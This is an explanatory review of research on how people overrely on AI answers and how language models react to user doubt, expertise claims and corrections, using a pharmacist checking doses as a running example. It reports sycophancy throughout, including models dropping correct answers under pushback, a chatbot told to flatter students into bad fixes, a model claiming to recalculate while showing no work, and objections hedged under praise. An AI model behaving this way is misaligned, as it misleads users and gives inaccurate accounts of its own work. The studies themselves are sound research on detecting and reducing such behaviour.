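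Blanchard and colleagues explain why this can happen by separating scepticism, verification and reliance. A user may suspect an answer and never check it, or check it and miss the mistake. Most experiments record only the final decision, so an ineffective warning could have failed at any of these steps. A pharmacist with a long queue already knows that "this chatbot can make mistakes", and the warning doesn't help her choose which of a hundred doses to look up. NEJM Clinician reports that a 20-hour AI course did not protect doctors from flawed advice either.

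Lessons about a particular model's weaknesses should be more useful, because people learn which of its answers to doubt. A developer can look for types of question on which the model often fails and write a rule for each, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". Users then learn the rules and practise applying them. Mozannar and colleagues tested this approach in 2023. It made people more accurate at classifying pictures with help from an image-recognition system, but not at answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model.

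Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed. They first checked whether the models' errors formed teachable patterns. They counted a type of question as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of those questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and together accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one type did, accounting for 11.2 percent. Easily remembered rules may therefore cover a smaller share of errors as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are scattered over many types of question.

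The patterns are also hard to find automatically. The method Mozannar and colleagues used did not come close to recovering the known patterns, so their participants may have learned poor rules. Stringham and colleagues then ran their own user study, in which the lessons made people better at predicting when the model would fail but did not make people and model together more accurate.

People can know that they should not trust an answer and still be unable to produce a better one. Domain expertise should matter most here, since a pharmacist who distrusts a dose can often work out the right one. However, users who learn to ignore the chatbot on a certain type of question also discard its right answers. A type of question can qualify as worth teaching even if the chatbot answers two thirds of such questions correctly. In that case, a pharmacist who ignores it on all of them gains only if she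 would be right more than two thirds of the time on her own.

### Questions instead of statements

An AI system can also phrase its explanation as a question, so that the user has to complete the reasoning. Instead of stating that a dose is too high for someone with kidney failure, a chatbot might ask what happens to the drug when the kidneys cannot clear it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found that people distinguished sound logic from flawed logic more accurately when the system asked such questions than when it gave causal explanations.

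This result concerns how well people judged arguments, not how often they rejected a system's wrong answers or kept its right ones. Also, a well-chosen question both encourages thought and points to the part of the answer that needs examining. Asking the pharmacist about the kidneys does this, while asking "are you sure?" doesn't identify any particular part. A system can ask the more useful question only if it has some idea of what the problem might be.

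Chatbots also increasingly ask clarifying questions to find out what users want before answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these questions affect how carefully people check the answer. They recruited 180 people through Prolific, and each worked through three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded, and the other half received a response straight away. The researchers assembled the responses from paragraphs that language models had written in advance.

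Two of the three responses each participant received broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would then recommend a lock that was suited to self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find this mistake without outside knowledge by comparing the response with the list of requirements on the screen.

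| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 61 | 68 |

The questions made people less critical of good and bad responses alike. People who had answered them felt better understood and more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant did not change. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60 percent of responses with such a mistake and 43 percent of those with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange makes people feel that the assistant understands them, even about things it has not understood.

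This is roughly the reverse of encouraging doubt, and it helps when the assistant is right rather than when it is wrong. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for faulty ones. If both kinds of mistake counted equally, the questions would improve people's judgements whenever the assistant was right more than about 46 percent of the time, but in the experiment it was right only a third of the time. In practice, accepting a lock that arrives too late may do more harm than asking for an unnecessary change. Some people who asked for changes to a correct response simply preferred something else, so the table overstates underreliance. The questions also produced responses that suited people better, which is a good reason to accept those responses.

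The study also suggests that a vague feeling of doubt rarely changes what people do. After the experiment, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90 percent of the time, almost the same as the 92 percent among those who had noticed nothing. Participants gave these answers from memory, and some may have claimed a suspicion they never had.

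### Admitting uncertainty

An AI system can express doubt about its answer with a number or in words. This helps only if the system expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure, but" mostly before wrong doses, the pharmacist learns which ones to check. If it says this before every dose, she gets only another general warning.

Kim and colleagues (2024) tested ways of wording uncertainty with people looking for medical information in a search engine built on a language model. Some answers expressed uncertainty in the first person and others impersonally. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite this work as evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduce overreliance. Zheng and colleagues describe the effect of first-person wording more broadly, as a drop in reliance on the model's answers. People may also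 rely less on correct answers, in which case the benefit depends on how well the model's expressions of uncertainty match its mistakes.

Showing confidence as a number has not clearly worked better. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues describe a more encouraging study, in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was. The match presumably matters more than the hedging, since random hedging would not help users decide which answers to question.

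### Explanations and sources

Sources give people something to compare an answer with, while explanations may only make it sound more complete. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, seeing the model's reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared explanations and sources in an experiment on factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, so they would have reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did noticeable inconsistencies in the response. They attribute the difference between sources and explanations to effort, because sources make an answer easier to check and explanations don't.

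It is less clear that people did much checking. Warren and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which participants opened one or more sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. People may have reacted to the presence or reputation of the sources without reading them. The researchers had selected sources with correct, high-quality information, but the same habit could be harmful when a chatbot finds its own citations. In the dermatology study, physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

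Warren and colleagues tried to make checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. They showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, gave a verdict on whether each claim was true, along with a level of certainty. Participants could click to read the two documents behind the verdict, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

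People overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong. Those who were given an explanation used the documents less, although they turned to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more relied on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the evidence, so the people who most needed to check the answers may have been the least likely to do so.

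People named the evidence as useful, but that doesn't prove it improved their decisions. The task also pushed them towards evaluating the AI. In a trial run, some spent so long on the documents that they ignored the system's verdict, so the researchers set a five-minute limit and stopped asking directly whether the claim was true. The result suggests that people will read evidence when it takes one click and they have little else to do, but a pharmacist checking a dose between phone calls has less time.

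Mistakes that contradict a source can be hard to spot even when the source is available. Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 21 people each saw one response that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error. One reason to expect better results from professionals is that an expert could recognise some factual errors without opening the source.

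### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific signal with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-5.1). The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

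Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be large or quite small, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and their average rating set the color of the light. The registered plan, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green only if it was 100 percent, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90 percent and the models' ratings were 95, 80 and 80 percent, the average would be 85 percent and the light would be red.

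The doctors thus had, in effect, a second opinion on every case. If the models detected the planted errors, red lights marked the diagnoses to reconsider, and doctors could have scored higher just by following the colours, without any extra thought. The trial can't separate this from the effect of greater caution. It had no group that saw only the general accuracy figure, and none that saw lights unrelated to the quality of the recommendation. Either group would have helped to show the effect of doubt alone.

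The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they combine the gain from any errors the doctors caught with the loss from any sound advice they rejected. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points on each. If the system were wrong in one case in 20, the same response would raise the average by less than a point, even if the lights never led a doctor to reject correct advice.

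The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it is. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that the researchers had altered, and a model may easily detect a mistake that it would not have made. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, which it would presumably detect less often. The other two models would help only where they did not make the same mistakes. A hospital would need to test such a light on a system's natural errors before relying on it.

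### Whether targeted prompts do better

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that targeted prompts look more promising than general ones. The general warning had no detectable effect on Kıyak's medical students, but when Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, error detection and appropriate reliance improved in three kinds of task. However, these were separate experiments with different people, tasks and systems, and none of the studies in the review compared risky and less risky kinds of content within the same experiment. Prompts that target a type of question can also fail, as Mozannar and colleagues' lessons did.

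A calculation gives a stronger reason to expect an advantage. It uses the rough effects of the forcing steps in the meal experiment, where people corrected 19 more wrong answers in every 100 and lost 5 more right ones. It assumes that a signal marks 70 percent of an AI system's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, and that people react to a marked answer as they did to a forcing step and treat unmarked answers as before. The table compares prompting people on every answer with prompting them only on marked answers.

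| AI accuracy | What the prompt covers | Extra errors fixed per 1,000 answers | Extra right answers lost per 1,000 answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Every answer | 47.5 | 37.5 | +10.0 |
| 75% | Marked answers only | 33.3 | 3.8 | +29.5 |
| 95% | Every answer | 9.5 | 47.5 | −38.0 |
| 95% | Marked answers only | 6.7 | 4.8 | +1.9 |

The signal misses some errors, so people fix fewer of them than with a general prompt, but they keep most of the right answers that a general prompt would lead them to abandon. It also interrupts them less often. At 95 percent accuracy, the signal would appear for 130 answers in 1,000 and add only about two right answers, so its value would depend mostly on how serious the errors were. If the user questions the chatbot instead of making the final choice, the result also depends on whether the model changes right answers when challenged.

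A poor signal would have no such advantage. If it marked right and wrong answers equally often, it would be a general warning shown at random. Given these effects, when the AI is 95 percent accurate, marking helps only if the signal is at least five times as likely to mark a wrong answer as a right one.

The table also holds only if people check unmarked answers as carefully as before, and they may not. In the mammography study, radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI tool failed to flag them. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues planned to keep showing the standard safety warnings even when the light was green, but in other experiments general warnings have done little to make people check.

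## How models react when a user doubts an answer without giving reasons

A user can doubt an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. A pharmacist who doubts a dose, for example, might type only "Are you sure?" This gives the model no new information about the drug or the patient, so it has only its own knowledge to draw on. It may check the dose and find a mistake or keep a right answer, but it may also drop a right answer simply because she objected.

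### What developers want and what training produces

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A version from early 2025 addressed sycophancy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted future models to be more like "a firm sounding board" than a source of praise. Such a model shouldn't back down as soon as a user seems displeased, but it still needs to back down when, for example, a pharmacist has spotted a real error.

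In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users, because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that was holding sycophancy in check.

Lee credits Laban and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models often dropped a correct answer when a user challenged it, and that the wording of the challenge mattered. The same year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across several AI assistants and linked it to preference training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people rate highly. Raters often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply.

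Preference training now looks like an incomplete explanation for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using copies their developers had released from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were at least 92 percent of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

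One test measured how often a model gave up a right answer under pushback. The rate was 59 to 78 percent in models that had only learned to predict text, and 43 to 68 percent in the finished models. The rate may have changed differently during the training of large commercial models, but outsiders can't check without copies of those models from earlier stages of training.

### How room to reason changes the outcome

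Most tests of this kind have counted only the right answers a model abandons. Lee also counted the wrong answers it corrected, and varied how much the model could write before giving a final answer.

The experiment used OLMo-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model saw a question with four options and had to pick a letter without reasoning first. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely, in up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and picked a letter again. Lee read both choices from the probabilities the model gave the four letters, because in early trials, software that searched the replies for an answer had often picked up options the model only mentioned.

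The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Wrong answers put right | Right answers turned wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
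| | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

On 1,000 MMLU questions with the short reply limit, Qwen3-4B corrected about 42 wrong answers and changed about 55 right ones to wrong ones. With the long limit, those numbers were about 147 and 90. The net loss of about 1.3 percentage points with the short limit could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −3.3 to +0.6), but the net gain of about 5.7 points with the long limit was statistically significant (2.9 to 8.5). Qwen3-8B's loss with the short limit was also statistically significant, while none of OLMo-2's changes was.

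Short token limits reduce corrections by cutting replies off. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 83 percent of Qwen3-4B's replies. Finished replies corrected 47 percent of wrong answers, while unfinished ones corrected 19 percent. Harder questions probably need longer replies, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

The gain may also come more from the chance to reason than from the user's doubt. These models had to give their first answer without any working, so their first chance to reason came when they replied to the challenge. Lee did not test a neutral follow-up, such as a request to solve the problem step by step, which would have separated the two effects. Many current chatbots already reason before they answer, so "Are you sure?" may help them less.

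The challenge raises a model's accuracy only if the model starts below its break-even accuracy. With full replies on the science questions, Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy was 93 percent, well above its actual 86 percent. OLMo-2's was 74 percent, just below its actual 77 percent. A model with Qwen3-4B's rates that was right 95 percent of the time would lose about one percentage point of accuracy when challenged.

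Users can't tell from how apologetic a reply sounds whether the model has changed its answer. When OLMo-2 wrote full replies on MMLU, it opened 80 percent of them with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only a fifth of its right answers. Qwen3-4B gave up even some answers it had rated as very likely, abandoning 11 percent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

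### Why it is hard to prevent only the harmful changes

Developers want a model to keep its right answers when a user doubts them but still correct its wrong ones. Lee tried to achieve this by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Lee found the pattern by comparing the model's internal state just before it kept a right answer with its state just before it gave one up.

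Strong enough steering made Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The share of right answers it abandoned when a user doubted them fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 percent to 1.5 percent. Accuracy did not change.

Lee proposes that when a model can't finish reasoning, caving and self-correction both come from a single tendency to change the answer. To test this, Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using only questions the model had got wrong, and it learned to predict whether the model would keep or fix its answer. The classifier also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were short, but with 1,024 tokens it added nothing to what the model's initial confidence already predicted.

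Lee didn't let the model reason in most of the steering tests, because long replies took a lot of compute to generate. Lee therefore tested steering mainly where caving and self-correction go together. Steering might be more selective when a model can reason, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

Steering a model only when its answer is right would avoid the loss, but that requires knowing when the answer is right. Lee built a detector that estimated whether an answer was right from the model's internal state. It improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect detector would have improved it by 6.9. Simply telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when its replies were short.

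All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which Lee compressed to run on a laptop. Lee used only one wording of the challenge and only multiple-choice questions. A model can probably correct itself more easily when the right answer is one of four listed options than when it has to work out a dose without any options.

### What a count of changed answers hides

Researchers often measure sycophancy by the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when a user pushes back. But a model can have a high flip rate either because it gives in to the user or because it checks its work and finds mistakes.

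Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, changed their answers. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to show how many changes the objection caused. In one set of tests, the models judged whether someone had acted wrongly in each of 240 short moral stories. The user then either stated the opposite view fairly confidently or mildly questioned the answer without offering a view. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models.

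| Model | User states the opposite view | User only expresses mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

There was almost no relation between how much a model gave way to a user's stated opinion and how much it gave way to doubt. When ten of the models were ranked on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. A test that uses stated opinions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to "Are you sure?". Opus 5's verdicts barely changed in response to either, even on stories where they had been inconsistent.

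Nobody can say whether a model's new verdict on a moral story is better than its old one, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a puzzle with a known answer. The models had to follow two counters through a series of steps and decide whether one of them ended above a threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation when challenged. It showed numerical work in 15 percent of its replies when the user had not objected, and in 70 to 91 percent after most of the polite objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of these reworked replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. In one case it said it was recalculating, but showed no calculation and gave a new value that was wrong. When the user stated the opposite view, Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A flip rate would not distinguish between the two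 models' changes.

A full calculation can also make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang inserted worked solutions into Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, some with an error in one step. Under two challenges that offered no alternative answer, the model corrected the flawed solution in 57 and 38 percent of replies, and abandoned a sound one in 6 and 4 percent. At either pair of rates, a challenge would correct as many answers as it spoiled if about 90 percent were right to begin with. The model abandoned wrong values more often when they came without working. However, this test covered only 21 versions of one puzzle, and working did not clearly protect right answers on new versions as it had on the original ones.

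Flip rates also mix sycophancy with uncertainty. If a model might have answered differently on another try, a user's objection may be a sensible reason to switch. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked a model each question 50 or 100 times to see how much its answers varied, then had it choose between its original answer and a new option. They call a switch pure sycophancy if the model had given the same answer every time. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched.

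| Questions | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In economics, GPT-5.4 switched about four times as often when its answers had varied, while in diagnosis the difference was small. But its answers varied on only about one in ten economics questions, so most of its switches in economics were still on questions it had answered consistently. The six open models that Guo and colleagues tested also usually switched more often when their answers had varied. For example, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7 percent of economics questions where it had been consistent and 77 percent where it had not.

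A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, so consistency doesn't show that it knows the answer. The model also had no way to improve its answer in this experiment, because the new option was always wrong. The results therefore show when models yield, but not whether yielding would help when the user is often right.

A test can distinguish agreeableness from good judgement only if it includes users who are right. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) placed an invented answer in the chat history and had the user object with a different one, using every pairing of right and wrong answers. A sycophantic model sides with the user whether or not the user is right, while a stubborn one keeps the earlier answer either way. On a question about a basketball rolling down a ramp, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting ended with the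 most expert answer every time, compared with 47 percent of the time for GPT-4.1. The paper used only two physics problems, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models.

### When the user claims expertise

If the pharmacist writes, "I'm a pharmacist, are you sure?", she still hasn't said what is wrong, but she has given the model some reason to give her doubt more weight than a layperson's. The available experiments attach the claim of expertise to a particular answer rather than to bare doubt, and most find that the claim makes models more likely to yield.

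Guo and colleagues presented the new option neutrally, as the user's own belief, or as an expert suggestion from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched most often when the suggestion came from experts. With GPT-5.4, expert backing mattered mainly on questions where the model's answers had varied, which is where deferring to an expert makes the most sense.

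Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested older models by adding a wrong suggestion to the question before the model answered, attributed either to the user ("I think the answer might be...") or to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often each model, after reasoning step by step, adopted the wrong answer on questions it had got right without a suggestion.

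| Model | User's own suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 18.4% |

Only Llama 3.1 gave in to the professor less often than to the user. Five of the six models made these switches less often when they reasoned than when they answered directly, but reasoning raised the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to the user from 8 to 17 percent. When a model did give in after reasoning, its reasoning sometimes contained calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggested answer. A user could mistake that reasoning for independent confirmation.

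A user's stated job also seems to affect how models respond. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with requests that contained a false statement. Some requests came from a student who wanted study resources and others from a professor who wanted academic papers. When the models objected, they tended to contradict the professor less openly than the student. They also objected less to statements from a textbook than to statements from a friend. However, the student and the professor made different requests, so their status may not fully explain the difference.

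None of these experiments compares true claims of expertise with false ones. A model given only the text can't distinguish a true claim from a false one in the same words. Real experts may show their expertise through details that an impostor would get wrong, but "I'm a pharmacist" contains none.

Some deference is still reasonable, because people who say they are pharmacists probably know more about doses, on average, than people who don't. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should give more weight to its own uncertainty and accept correction, while one for patients should keep its answer when challenged. That would suit a hospital system that checks who its users are, but in a public chatbot anyone could weaken a correct warning by claiming to be a physician.

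### Whether users notice

Bo and colleagues tested what happens when the user is mistaken and the model agrees. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs each to repair with help from a chatbot. Each program contained four planted errors. Participants first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received a list of the user's apparent misconceptions, but the researchers told one of them to be sycophantic. Every student used both chatbots, one for each program.

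With the sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 5 percent of the possible improvement in the program's performance, which was statistically indistinguishable from none, compared with 49 percent with the other chatbot. They brought misconceptions to both at similar rates, but they relied on unhelpful advice in 47 percent of the interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent with the other.

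Half of the 24 students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only 7 described a difference related to agreement. The students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some who had noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. Several said that in everyday use they tried asking chatbots "Are you sure?", without much success.

The gap is probably larger than in ordinary use, because one chatbot was instructed to agree and the other had unusually good information about the student's mistakes. Even so, one student dismissed a correct warning that a program was overfitting (learning its examples too closely) and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the warning. A domain expert would have fewer misconceptions and would more easily recognise empty agreement, but the study included no experts.

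Even when a model disagrees, it may not say so clearly. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the models objected to the false statement in 65 percent of their replies to the students and professors. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the statement was wrong. The others hedged, for instance by calling it an oversimplification. In 29 percent of all replies, the models mixed objections with praise or agreement, which usually came first. Replies averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up only two or three of those lines.

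The researchers then showed such replies to 300 online workers, who rated how accurate each false statement was before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the statement. After reading one, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47 percent of the time and German speakers 44 percent, compared with 29 percent for both groups after a hedged objection. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that agreed first and then hedged significantly changed the ratings. The Chinese participants reported more education than the others, so language may not explain the difference.

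Models objected more openly when the user asked directly whether a statement was true, so a user who wants a clear verdict may do better to quote the doubtful claim and ask about it than to mention it in passing. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Wait a minute", models objected to false statements more often and in some cases hedged less, but they also objected to some true statements.

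## How well models use a correction that carries information

A pharmacist who knows what is wrong with a dose can do more than ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" She can write that the dose is ten times too high, or that it should be 500 milligrams, not 5,000. Because these corrections contain information about the error, they should lead the model to fix more answers than a question that only expresses doubt. Recent experiments mostly support this, although models still fail to act on many sound corrections.

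### Vague and specific feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much the detail in a correction matters. They took 500 difficult requests, many about software, mathematics or logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced 2,000 faulty versions of the answers by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a related one, or reversing a piece of logic. In the paper's example of an omission, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account instead. Annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and found 92 percent of them clearly wrong.

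Gemini also wrote three short replies to each faulty answer, in the style of a hurried user. The vaguest was something like "Nope", the next named the problem, and the most detailed explained how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with or without one of these replies. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

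| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The models were told to improve the answer even when they received no feedback, so the top row shows the effect of a plain request to revise. Compared with that condition, Gemini 3 Flash left about a quarter fewer errors unfixed when the feedback was "wrong", nearly half fewer when it named the problem, and two thirds fewer when it explained the fix. Qwen3-8B gained much more from an explanation of the fix than from a description of the problem, presumably because it often couldn't work out the fix itself.

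These figures are approximate, because the researchers tested the two vaguer levels on only 400 answers each and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B than its tables do. A separate breakdown suggests that replying "wrong" doesn't help with every kind of error. When the planted error reversed cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 80 percent after that reply and 85 percent with no feedback, though chance could explain the difference.

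All the answers in this experiment were faulty and all the feedback was correct, so the experiment measures the correction rate but not how often a mistaken expert would lead the model to change a right answer.

### Corrections from real conversations

Planted errors may be easier for a model to find than natural ones, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints and corrections that users had typed in real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70 percent of the issues without seeing the user's complaint or correction and 89 percent with it. Qwen3-8B resolved 26 percent without it and 53 percent with it.

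The gains of 19 and 27 points suggest that real feedback is useful, but the measurement is not very reliable. The judge assessed whether a revision did what the user had asked, not whether it was right. If a user wrote only "That is incorrect", the judge had no description of the error to check the revision against. When people assessed 65 of the real cases, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors, so the figures for those are much more trustworthy, even though the real conversations are closer to what a pharmacist does.

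The researchers also removed feedback that would not improve the answer for other people asking the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This filter removed about half of the real feedback. It suits a study of what developers could use for training, but it would also have removed the pharmacist's remark about her patient's kidneys, so we can learn little from the results about how well models use private knowledge.

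### Automated judges and the uncorrected answer

Developers often have one language model compare two answers, then train another model to produce answers like the one it prefers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each revision made with feedback to the one made without it. In three of the four combinations of model and data, Gemini more often preferred the revision made without feedback, although feedback had led to more repairs in all four.

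That preference can be reasonable, because if both revisions fixed the error, the one made without feedback may be better written. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error.

| Errors and revising model | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
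| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The figures for real conversations are weaker evidence, because the verdicts with a kappa of 0.24 determined which answers counted as fixed. But even on planted errors, the judge failed to pick the fixed answer in 45 percent of cases from Gemini 3 Flash.

The judge could recognise the errors when little else differed between two answers, choosing the original over its faulty copy more than 96 percent of the time. Revisions made without feedback polished the style more, which may have distracted the judge from the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suspect that models are poor judges of mistakes they can't repair. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88 percent of the time for errors it could repair unaided, and 72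 percent for errors it could repair only with feedback.

This matters for training because a biased judge would reward the polished answer that still contains the error. The corrections most at risk would be those that tell the model something it could not have found out alone, which experts are best placed to give. The bias may also explain why Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that feedback in conversations was too noisy to be a good training signal, since they too used an automated scorer. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so the effect on training is a prediction. They also had no human verdicts to check the judge's preferences against, because the answers were too long and varied for their annotators to compare reliably.

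### Feedback that withholds the answer

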